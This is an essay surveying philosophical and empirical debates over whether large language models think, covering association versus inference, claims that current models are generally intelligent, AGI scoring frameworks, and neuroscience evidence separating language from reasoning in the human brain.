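The argument is valid, because if both premises are true, a thinking ChatGPT would be both rational and not rational, which is impossible. Gottlieb and colleagues count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. This standard is undemanding, since people make plenty of mistakes and still meet it.

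Stoljar and Zhang argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it would not be rational, because it would constantly draw conclusions about the world from premises about words. Suppose it concludes that Paris is in France. On their account, its premises would be about patterns in English text, for instance that "France" often comes after "Paris is in", and such patterns don't establish where Paris is. In a similar example that Rapaport quotes, people may well write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", but that is no reason to believe that pigs fly. Philosophers call this kind of mistake a use-mention fallacy, as when someone argues that Paris must be small because "Paris" has only five letters.

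Premises about words may be more useful than this suggests. If nearly everyone who writes about Paris places it in France, that is good evidence that it is there, as long as people mostly tell the truth about where cities are. To reason this way, ChatGPT would need some grasp of that condition, which is about the world and not only about words.

It is also unclear why the model's premises would have to be about words. A woman may learn everything she knows about an election from printed words, but her beliefs are about the election. According to Millière and Buckner, a state inside a model represents something if it carries information about that thing, if the model uses the information, and if there is some standard by which the state could be wrong. Mollo and Millière argue that training can supply this standard when it favors factually accurate answers. Experiments can help to settle whether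 particular states meet these conditions, and Stoljar and Zhang's argument works only if they do not.

Stoljar and Zhang allow that ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about words. If so, its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking about tokens at best. Even if this is a poor sort of thinking, a system that makes mostly correct inferences about tokens is rational by their definition. The argument would then show only that ChatGPT does not think about the world.

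Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise, that thinkers are rational. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining a supposed thinker who never responds correctly to evidence, and say it would be better to assume that this individual isn't a thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues see no reason to assume this, because an irrational thinker still makes inferences, even if they are incorrect, and making an inference is thinking. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

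They check this against several theories of inference. Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion. She can be wrong about that and still be inferring, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing it. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that an inference follows a formal rule that is built into the mind and need not be conscious. A mind built to follow a bad rule, such as "if it rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it rained", would still be making inferences, though bad ones.

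This shows that making mistakes doesn't disqualify a thinker. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that they were asking when we have grounds to speak of inference at all. If a system never moved from a reason to something the reason supports, we might doubt that it was inferring anything. Gottlieb and colleagues call things that reasons do not govern at all, such as rocks, "arational" rather than irrational. They accept that language models are probably arational, but they think an arational mind could still think.

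### Thinking by association

When someone hears the word "unscrupulous" and lawyers come to mind, we say the word made her think of lawyers. One idea has set off another because the two are linked in her mind, but she hasn't concluded anything about lawyers. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think, they probably think only in this way. They do not claim to have shown that the models have mental states.

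The fact that a neural network consists of weighted connections does not show that it can only associate. The human brain also consists of connected cells, and people can still follow a rule. Gottlieb and colleagues are making a claim about how thoughts lead to other thoughts, which cannot be established from the wiring alone.

They distinguish association from inference by what can change them. Their example, from Mandelbaum, is a person who eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards the smell makes her feel sick. Learning that someone had poisoned the fish, and that lutefisk itself was not to blame, won't stop the nausea, but extinction or counterconditioning might. In extinction, the first thing keeps occurring without the second. For example, a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell will eventually stop if no food follows. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite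 value to the response, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. These values need not involve any conscious feeling.

By this test, a transition from one thought to another is probably associative if only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change it, and reasons can't. The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain surgery, which could disrupt any transition, so we couldn't tell from them what kind it was.

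Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing a trained model.

Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model whose only training text was "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "sleep", it answers "furiously". The developers then pretrain it further on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", and the model gradually comes to answer "peacefully". Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction. It resembles Pavlov's dog and the bell, but one could also say that the model has received thousands of pieces of evidence about how people use the word "sleep".

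A better example for their side is a finding by Berglund and colleagues, which Hussain and colleagues cite as a weakness of the models. After training on sentences of the form "A is B", models often failed to learn that B is A. A model trained on a statement that a certain person composed a certain piece might be unable to name the composer when given the piece. Someone who treated the first fact as a reason to believe the second would not have this difficulty, whereas an association can easily run in only one direction. But when the sentence was in the context window, the models could reverse it. The evidence for mere association is therefore much stronger for what a model learns in training than for what it does with text in its context window.

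A model trained on many internet forum posts may respond to a user with "that's a stupid question". Fine-tuning on human ratings makes such answers rarer. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to a shock collar, because a low score attaches a negative value to the response and discourages it.

Raising a model's temperature setting might make it answer "Where is Paris?" in several different ways. But the setting affects every answer and does not target the link between Paris and France. Gottlieb and colleagues compare it to electrodes that make a person think of food whenever she does mathematics, which would tell us nothing about how she does mathematics without them. They therefore set aside changing settings as an indirect method.

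Chatting is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues, because users seem to give models reasons all the time. If a prompt says that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4, a model can find the rule 2*x* + 1 and answer 9. They grant that this looks like learning, and not much like associative learning, but they still deny that it is a response to reasons.

Their main argument is that a model can't come to believe what a user tells it in a chat, so what the user says can't be the model's reason for doing anything. If a user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, this is a good reason to stop saying that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. But a fact can be *someone's* reason only if she believes it. A model's lasting beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, and chatting doesn't change the weights.

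They also consider whether a message could work by redirecting the model's attention. Following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, they say that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it. For example, an employer might skip part of a CV because of a conclusion drawn from prejudice. We would have to know whether a model makes inferences before we could know whether its attention is of this kind.

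### A model that accepts a counterexample

Suppose a user asks a model whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. The model says that it is. The user asks it to try *n* = 40. The model calculates

$$40^2 + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 \times 41$$

and withdraws its claim. It then adds that 41 won't work either, since the result is 1763, or 41 × 43.

The model has not gone through extinction, because a single example was enough, and it has not gone through counterconditioning, because nobody rewarded or punished it. A reason seems to have changed what the model says, and the change extends to a number the user never mentioned.

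Gottlieb and colleagues would reply that the model has no new belief, since its weights have not changed. But they count passing judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. Even if lasting beliefs must be in the weights, a passing judgment could be in the vectors that the network computes from the conversation. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and admit that she was wrong, though she will forget it within an hour. It would be strange to deny that the argument was her reason for admitting it.

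They could also say that the message leaves the old transition unchanged and only gives the model a different starting point. The question alone still leads to "yes", while the question together with the counterexample leads to "no", and training might have established both links. This is true of the model, but much the same could be said of a person. After hearing a counterexample, she also starts from a new state, with more information. If that means reasons never change a transition, then no human thought would count as inference under this test.

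In the conclusion of their paper, they say that chatting doesn't seem to be extinction or counterconditioning, and that we may need to know whether the models infer before we can decide whether chatting is rational. But their argument depends on the claim that reasons can't change a model's transitions, and we can't tell whether that claim is true if we can't tell whether chatting supplies reasons. So the test does not show that the models only associate.

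One correction does not show that they infer, either. The formula is famous, so it may have been in the model's training data. The model may also withdraw its claim whenever a user objects. A better experiment would use an unfamiliar claim and vary the objection. In the example, the user could object just as firmly with *n* = 39, which gives the prime number 1601. A model that withdraws its claim in both cases is responding to pressure. If it withdraws only when the number really is a counterexample, and does so across many new claims, its answers depend on whether one statement supports or refutes another. This is a fair test of the behavior, although a critic could still ask what produces it.

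### Models trained by reward to reason

Gottlieb and colleagues discuss training on human ratings, but reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero also learn from rewards based on checking their answers. This training seems to fit their account well, since the rewards encourage some answers and discourage others, much as food and shocks change a dog's behavior.

But a reward can strengthen a procedure as well as a link between two ideas. If the problems keep changing, strengthening the link between one problem and its answer does little good, but strengthening a habit of checking each step helps, and R1-Zero did begin to recheck its work. A child may learn long division because her teacher marks each answer right or wrong. The marks explain how she learned the method, but we have to see what she does with a new problem to find out whether she reasons.

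Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between transitions that depend on particular contents and transitions that apply to any content. An example of the first is a model continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". In the second, a person can conclude "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", whatever P and Q are. A system that only links particular contents is associating them, while one that applies a general procedure is at least closer to inference.

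Wu and colleagues found a general procedure in a transformer that they trained on short computer programs. A program might set *a* to 7, then *b* to *a*, then *c* to *b*, and ask for the value of *c*. The network relied on shortcuts early in training, but it later learned to follow the chain from one variable to the next, whichever variables and values the program used. The researchers confirmed that it was using this method by altering its internal states. So a transformer can learn to do more than link particular contents. But this one was trained for a single formal task, and a model trained on general text may work differently.

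G. Kim and colleagues found that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it. For example, the argument "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, but a model may reject it because the conclusion is false. Lampinen and colleagues found that models, like people, reason more accurately when the logical answer is also the believable one. These findings are what we would expect from a system in which rules and associations compete, and they don't fit the idea that the models only associate.

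A reasoning model's written steps are weaker evidence of thinking than they look. When a person works out a proof on paper, each line normally helps to produce the next. Millière and Buckner report that the logical quality of a model's chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right. Some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains of thought. If a model writes "this contradicts step 2, so step 2 must be wrong", we still need to know whether the contradiction affected its answer. Researchers can test this by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes.

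Gottlieb and colleagues could also reply that a mechanism inside a language model might follow rules although the model itself only associates. Similarly, human vision involves something like inference, because the brain has to work out the shape of an object from incomplete information, but the visual system does this, and we do not say that a person infers whenever she sees. The reply is a reasonable warning about mechanisms such as the one Wu and colleagues found. It is harder to apply when a model withdraws a claim in a conversation, because the model's own answer changes.

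### Inference as refined association

All of this assumes that association and inference are different things. Buckner, who co-wrote *The Philosophy of Language Models*, rejects a sharp division between them. In a 2019 paper, "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds", he argued that the simplest form of inference is a refined kind of association. He wanted a theory that could cover animals and infants, who can't state premises in language.

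As Gottlieb and colleagues retell it, his example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick can be deadly. These lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. A lioness who sees a giraffe there recognizes the situation as similar to earlier ones and attacks. She can tell a setting where a giraffe is dangerous from one where it is prey, so she does more than react to the sight of a giraffe, though she follows no formal rule. If the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe, she makes a bad inference and gets kicked.

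The lioness would probably count as an associative thinker under Gottlieb and colleagues' test, because only further experience, not argument, will change her behavior. Buckner would say that she infers. They could agree about everything she does and still disagree about whether she infers, so part of the dispute is over how much the word "inference" should cover. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the line between association and inference may not be perfectly sharp.

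If Buckner is right, a language model could think by association and make inferences at the same time. His standard, which is close to Hofstadter's "seeing as", excludes some systems that have learned to connect two things. A dog that salivates at a bell, for example, has only one response to one signal. Millière and Buckner say that a language model would need general procedures that respond to the structure of its input, not just memorized pairs of inputs and outputs. A model that had learned only that "penguin" goes with "bird" would fail this standard. It would have a much better claim to meet it if it could use the connection to answer an unfamiliar question and drop it when "Penguin" meant the publisher.

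## The view that they already think in a general way

Some researchers think the one-type view credits language models with too little. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models have artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defend related views on different grounds.

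### Breadth and depth

According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues think that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, so they begin with clear cases. People have general intelligence, but a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is far better than people at sums. It lacks breadth, meaning abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. A system also needs depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. It doesn't need perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has, and it doesn't have to work like a brain.

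In an account for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes the commentary's three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test that other researchers reported in March 2025, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people. The next level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two levels.

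The Turing test result is weaker evidence than it sounds. A machine can't be more human than a person, so one that outscores people is matching the judges' idea of how a person types. The second level is more impressive, and Chen and colleagues point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence. But the same performance may be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an olympiad medal is a good sign that the medalist can follow a film. A model can have one of these abilities without the other, so researchers have to test each separately.

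Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a related objection in the comments at Daily Nous. Shoppers can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but if they knew that many people had been making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, if we know that an answer came from an unaided human brain, we know something about how the person produced it. Maudlin therefore denies that it is biased to want more evidence from a machine. This seems right, but it is a reason to look inside the models rather than to conclude that they aren't intelligent.

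### Bodies, agency and learning

Chen and colleagues answer several standard objections by conceding that the models lack something but denying that intelligence requires it. To the objection that the models lack bodies, they reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

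Hawking is a poor example, since he had a body and decades of experience of the world. Will Conner, another commenter, added that people who make this objection usually care less about limbs than about feedback. They think a general intelligence has to act, see what happens and adjust. An agent that runs code and reads the error messages gets some such feedback, but a model that answers a single question gets none. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary defines AGI by the tasks that humans can do, yet dismisses those that involve movement as an anthropocentric requirement.

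On agency, Chen and colleagues agree that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to give them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. This is close to what Newport says about drives. He could agree with them on all the facts here and disagree only about whether an oracle has all of intelligence or one part of it.

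Their reply about learning concerns how much data models need, whereas Newport's complaint is that a deployed model can't get better through use. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well now, but both can also keep learning, and a master who could never learn another opening would lack that ability.

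They also count a system as having a world model if it can answer questions about what would happen if a situation were different. Language models can often do this. For example, a model can answer that a dropped glass would be less likely to break if the floor were carpeted. But general knowledge about glasses and carpets is enough to produce that answer, so the answer doesn't show that the model keeps track of a changing situation.

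### When the target is also the test

The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that the evidence is circular. Humanlike conversation might once have been a sign of thought in a machine, but companies now design language models to produce it, so a model that converses well shows only that the design worked. Salvaggio would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and he thinks the claim that it does know the law is a further inference.

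His objection is strongest for behavior, such as a thoughtful tone, that a system can learn to produce without the ability it is supposed to indicate. It is much harder to see how a model could learn to prove unfamiliar theorems correctly without acquiring some mathematical ability. Schools also train students for exams, and we still treat the results as evidence of ability if the questions are new. Salvaggio accepts something similar for programming, where he says it is hard to tell a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that codes.

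He attributes the commentary's mistake to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Philosophers usually call that behaviorism. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it does, including its effects on other states inside the system, so they would also want to know what happens between the question and the answer.

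In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that very different processes can produce similar behavior. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before. This doesn't show that they could reason about people in any other setting. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human evaluators, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident answer.

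This is a good reason not to infer a humanlike process from matching answers. But the researchers found the difference by looking at more behavior, including how each side responded to uncertainty, so broader tests can reveal some of what is missing from a final score. A different process may still be intelligent, and Chen and colleagues expect machine intelligence to be alien in some ways.

### Hinton's Grand Canyon example

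Hinton bases his argument on a chatbot's misreading of one sentence. In the version in i24NEWS's *מחקר מטלטל של אנתרופיק חושף*, a user tells a chatbot that he saw the Grand Canyon flying to Chicago. The chatbot objects that the Grand Canyon is too big to fly to Chicago. When the user explains that he was the one flying, the chatbot says it misunderstood. Hinton asks what the chatbot is doing when it interprets a sentence correctly, if we say that it misunderstood this one.

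The choice of word proves little, because people also say that a phone misheard them. The chatbot's behavior is better evidence. It has to connect "flying" with the canyon and use the fact that canyons are too big to fly to make the mistake, then connect "flying" with the speaker to correct it, without reinterpreting the rest of the sentence. But linguists have long used sentences like this one, so a model may have been trained on the correction. It would be fairer to give the model new sentences, such as "I saw the lighthouse cycling to work", and ask it who arrived at work and whether the lighthouse moved.

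Hinton also makes a broader claim on the Big Technology podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*: "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question." This is false as a general rule, since a look-up table could contain the right answer, but it is much more plausible as an explanation of how a language model answers so many new questions. Even if Hinton is right, he has shown only that the models understand language, which the one-type view already accepts. He would need a further argument to show that they also have the rest of human cognition.

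### Intelligence as prediction

In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas claims that intelligence is prediction. If he is right, a system that predicts text is doing the same sort of thing as a brain, rather than imitating intelligence by some unrelated method.

Antikythera's *Generality*, the ninth chapter of the book, applies this to a popular division of human thought into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Researchers found that chatbots tend to take similar shortcuts when they answer at once, but avoid many of the errors when they write a chain of thought. The same network performs the same basic operation in both cases. Agüera y Arcas suggests that people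 may also have only one system, which can work in a single step or in many.

He also argues that reasoning evolved without requiring a new kind of mechanism. Bumblebees can learn to pull a string for a sugary reward by watching other bees do it, and *Portia* spiders solve difficult problems slowly, in many small steps. He treats text as something like an additional sense, and cites a 2023 study in which a language model judged the similarity of colors, pitches and tastes from descriptions alone. Its judgments generally correlated well with people's, so text evidently carries a lot of information about the other senses.

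If Agüera y Arcas is right that every kind of thinking is prediction, a model that predicts well might have the basic mechanism and still lack some of the abilities that can be built on it. All the programs on a computer use the same small set of instructions, yet a spreadsheet can't play chess. Similarly, a person's brain may predict what she will see, what a friend will say and how her own actions will turn out, while a language model could predict what someone will say but not how its own actions will turn out. So we would still have to find out which abilities a particular model has.

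### Measuring the whole range

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly, and treated each group as evidence of an underlying ability.

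Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points and divided it into narrower skills. For example, a system might have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, or recall the ending of a story from the day before. They specified tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so that other people could assess a system with the best tests available. Their scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, were:

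| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70, with none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can disguise such gaps, an effect they call "capability contortions". For instance, a model with a very large context window can seem to remember a project when it is only rereading the files.

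The total depends on giving every ability the same weight. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses, and uses a family of averages that can penalize imbalance:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* is a score, *n* is the number of abilities, and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With scores of 90 and 10, the result is the ordinary average of 50 when *p* is 1. It falls to 30 as *p* approaches 0, and to 18 when *p* is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, not 57%.) These figures depend partly on how he treats scores of zero. A single zero would reduce many of the averages to zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. Making that number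 a thousand times smaller would halve GPT-5's result at *p* = 0.

Neither total shows whether a system thinks. A blind person would lose most of the 14 points for visual processing and visual working memory, and Fourati's method would penalize her further, but nobody would doubt her general intelligence. Chen and colleagues can therefore say that a model may have gaps and still be generally intelligent. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not meet the standard of a well-educated adult, because they would have to match such an adult across the full range of abilities. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether doing a task only when prompted is enough.

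Another framework, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), lists ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of the people each system outperforms. This would compare AI systems with ordinary people better than a points total does, but the published profiles are for hypothetical systems.

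Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tested real models. They first adapted a standard adult intelligence test for six models from around 2024. Five of the six scored at or above the 99th percentile for verbal comprehension. On perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles, all but one scored below the 1st percentile. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 10th.

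They then wrote harder tests, including 39 algebra problems about balanced scales, each presented both in words and in pictures. In an easy one, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, and the model has to say what balances one triangle. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 35 of the problems in words but only 27 in pictures. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 in each form. In their May 2026 paper, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models are strong in language-based symbols, not in reasoning that works across formats. The older results fit that conclusion, but the newest model shows no such gap on this task. It did less well at spotting what was missing from a picture, scoring 80%, up from 53% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

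### Many types of thinking, or one applied widely

A defender of the general view could say that Gemini 3.1 Pro can reason in a way that is specific to neither words nor pictures. A defender of the one-type view could reply that the model converts a picture into something like a description, then processes that as it does any other input. Both explanations predict the score of 38 out of 39, and a wider range of tests would not decide between them. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do rather than how it does it, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues caution that people and models may use different mechanisms for the same task.

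One way to choose is to interfere with a model and see which abilities fail together. i24NEWS describes an Anthropic study from July 2026 that did this with Claude. The researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on an animal that spins webs. The concept "spider" became active inside the network, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that concept with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They then suppressed the whole set of internal representations that included "spider". Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

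This suggests that fluent language and multistep reasoning depend on partly different processes in Claude. If so, "language processing" may be too narrow a name for what the model does. But damage tends to affect difficult tasks before easy ones, so the result could also mean that reasoning needs more of the same process. To rule that out, researchers would also have to find a change that garbles a model's sentences but leaves its reasoning intact.

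## Is processing language a kind of thinking? Evidence from the human brain

The one-type view treats processing language and understanding what someone means as a single ability. Anthropic's experiment on Claude gives one reason to doubt this, because Claude could still write fluently after researchers suppressed the activity it needed for multistep reasoning. Neuroscientists have found a much clearer separation in people, whose brains handle language and reasoning largely in different places. If processing language isn't a kind of thinking in people, it may not be in language models either, even when they do it well.

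*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of this research. The paper uses "thought" to mean knowledge of the world and reasoning with that knowledge, and "language" to mean the ability to produce and interpret structured sequences of words, so an ordinary conversation involves both.

### The language network

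Researchers find the language network with a procedure called a localizer. They scan a person's brain while she reads sentences, and again while she reads strings of made-up words such as "blunker". The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences form a connected set in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly in the left hemisphere.

The network responds most to sentences, less to lists of real words, and least to made-up words. The extra response to real words suggests that it looks up their meanings, and the extra response to sentences suggests that it combines those meanings. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active both when people talk and when they listen. Many textbooks name Broca's area and Wernicke's area as the brain's language centers, but Fedorenko and colleagues describe their roles more narrowly, with Broca's area planning the movements of speech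 and Wernicke's area perceiving speech sounds.

So the network does more than check grammar. In "the bank turned her down, so she asked her brother", it can register that the bank refused and the woman asked. But a listener has to infer that she needed money, which requires knowing what people want from banks.

### Thinking without language

Brain damage can destroy much of a person's language, a condition called aphasia. Arithmetic is a good test of the abilities that remain, because it also has a kind of grammar. Swapping the numbers in 10 − 5 changes the answer, just as swapping the nouns in "the dog chased the man" changes who did the chasing. Varley and colleagues (2005) gave a range of number problems to patients with severe grammatical difficulties, who did as well as people without brain damage. Apperly and colleagues (2006) tested how well a patient with severely impaired grammar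 could reason about false beliefs, including what one person thinks another believes, and this patient also did as well as healthy people.

Many of these studies involve only one patient or a few, but if even one man can do algebra after losing most of his language, algebra doesn't require intact language. He might still have needed language to learn it. Deaf children whose parents don't sign are better evidence of whether learning requires language, since some of them have almost none for years. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some of their reasoning develops late.

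Scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Fedorenko and colleagues describe the language network as largely "silent" while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Mathematics, logic and code instead engage the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task, and thinking about others' beliefs engages the theory of mind network. The result for code is the most surprising, because code, like language, has a vocabulary and syntax.

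The language network does respond during at least one kind of nonverbal task. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) found that it responded when people judged events in pictures, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. They also tested people with aphasia caused by damage to the language network, who judged the pictures as well as people without aphasia did. The network was therefore active during the task but not necessary for it, which a scan alone could not have shown.

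People can also use language well when their reasoning is impaired. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, can have an intellectual disability but use words and grammar almost normally. Some people with brain damage speak well but struggle to solve problems. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to how well a person can reason, and we have no reason to think it is a better guide for a chatbot.

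Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly for communication, citing evidence from how languages are designed. For instance, languages tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to say and to follow. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between directly related words add up to 13. The total would be 15 with Japanese word order, and 20 and 22 with two orders that languages rarely use. This is good evidence that communication shaped languages. But something made for communication can also help people think, just as written numerals are useful for both recording debts and doing long division.

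### Evidence that language helps people think

The patients who reason well may not be typical. Baldo and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, searched large sets of patient data for anyone who reasoned well despite a severe language impairment. In one test, patients had to use the examiner's feedback to work out rules for sorting cards. Seventy percent of patients completed at least two of the six categories, but none with a severe language impairment did. In another test, patients put pictures in order to tell a story. Nine of the ten best performers had no aphasia, and the tenth had a mild form. Of the four patients with Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but have great trouble understanding words, one scored 70% and three were among the ten worst.

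Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well on both tests. Baldo and colleagues therefore agree that reasoning is independent of grammar, but their results don't show whether it is also independent of understanding words. Fedorenko and colleagues offer another explanation. The language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so a large injury often damages both. The card test included too few severely affected patients to rule this out.

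Other studies suggest that language makes some kinds of thinking easier. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* cites research in which people with aphasia could think in abstract categories but were slower and less accurate than others. In an earlier experiment, adults had to find their bearings by combining the shape of a room with another kind of cue, such as the color of a wall. They did worse when they had to repeat sentences at the same time. But repeating sentences also takes up attention, and some people with severe aphasia can still find their way around.

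Watumull's *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* goes much further, claiming that language creates thoughts. He argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, but any view of this kind has to account for patients who can reason without much language. The evidence fits better with the idea that language helps with some kinds of thinking than with the idea that thinking requires it.

### Formal and functional competence

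Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this research to AI in "Dissociating language and thought in large language models" (2024). They distinguished formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language together with reasoning, knowledge of the world and social understanding). "The trophy don't fit" is a formal mistake. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too big" is a functional mistake, because the sentence is grammatical but its explanation makes no sense.

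In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) imagines a system with only the first kind of competence. When a user asks why US states have different birds as mascots, it replies, "Birds build nests in many states." The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but it doesn't answer the question. Current language models rarely fail like this, so they must have some functional competence.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had mastered formal competence but were much less reliable at functional tasks. The gains in mathematics from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggest that this judgment is out of date, but the distinction between formal and functional competence is still useful. Developers produced part of the improvement by rewarding correct answers, which fits the idea that functional competence takes more than learning the patterns of sentences.

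In a more recent essay, *Language Is Not All You Need* (Daedalus, 2026), Joshua Tenenbaum points out that even GPT-2 can predict activity in the human language network. Tenenbaum, one of Mahowald's co-authors, is a cognitive scientist at MIT who builds computer models of human reasoning. To test this kind of prediction, researchers give the same sentences to the model and to people in a scanner, fit a formula that predicts the brain responses from the model's internal vectors, and check the formula on new sentences. GPT-2 also helps predict how much readers slow down at a surprising twist. Its vectors must therefore carry some of the same information about sentences as the brain does. But this doesn't show that GPT-2 processes the information in the same way as the brain, or that later models do nothing more.

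Tenenbaum is writing about small models like GPT-2 when he says that models "fall far short" of functional competence, and he describes newer ones as uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got every question right on a very hard high school mathematics contest but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. That record would be astonishing in a human contestant. The scores don't show what went wrong, since a model that can do the mathematics may still misread a question or a picture.

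He also cites a study from January 2025 in which models that could identify the colors of blocks in a picture struggled to judge whether the stack would fall. He describes a program that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates what happens next. It matches people's judgments closely without any training on falling towers. In a later experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table and judged which color would lose more blocks if someone bumped it. Tenenbaum and his colleagues used a language model to translate each description into a simulation program. The simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as simulations had when people saw pictures.

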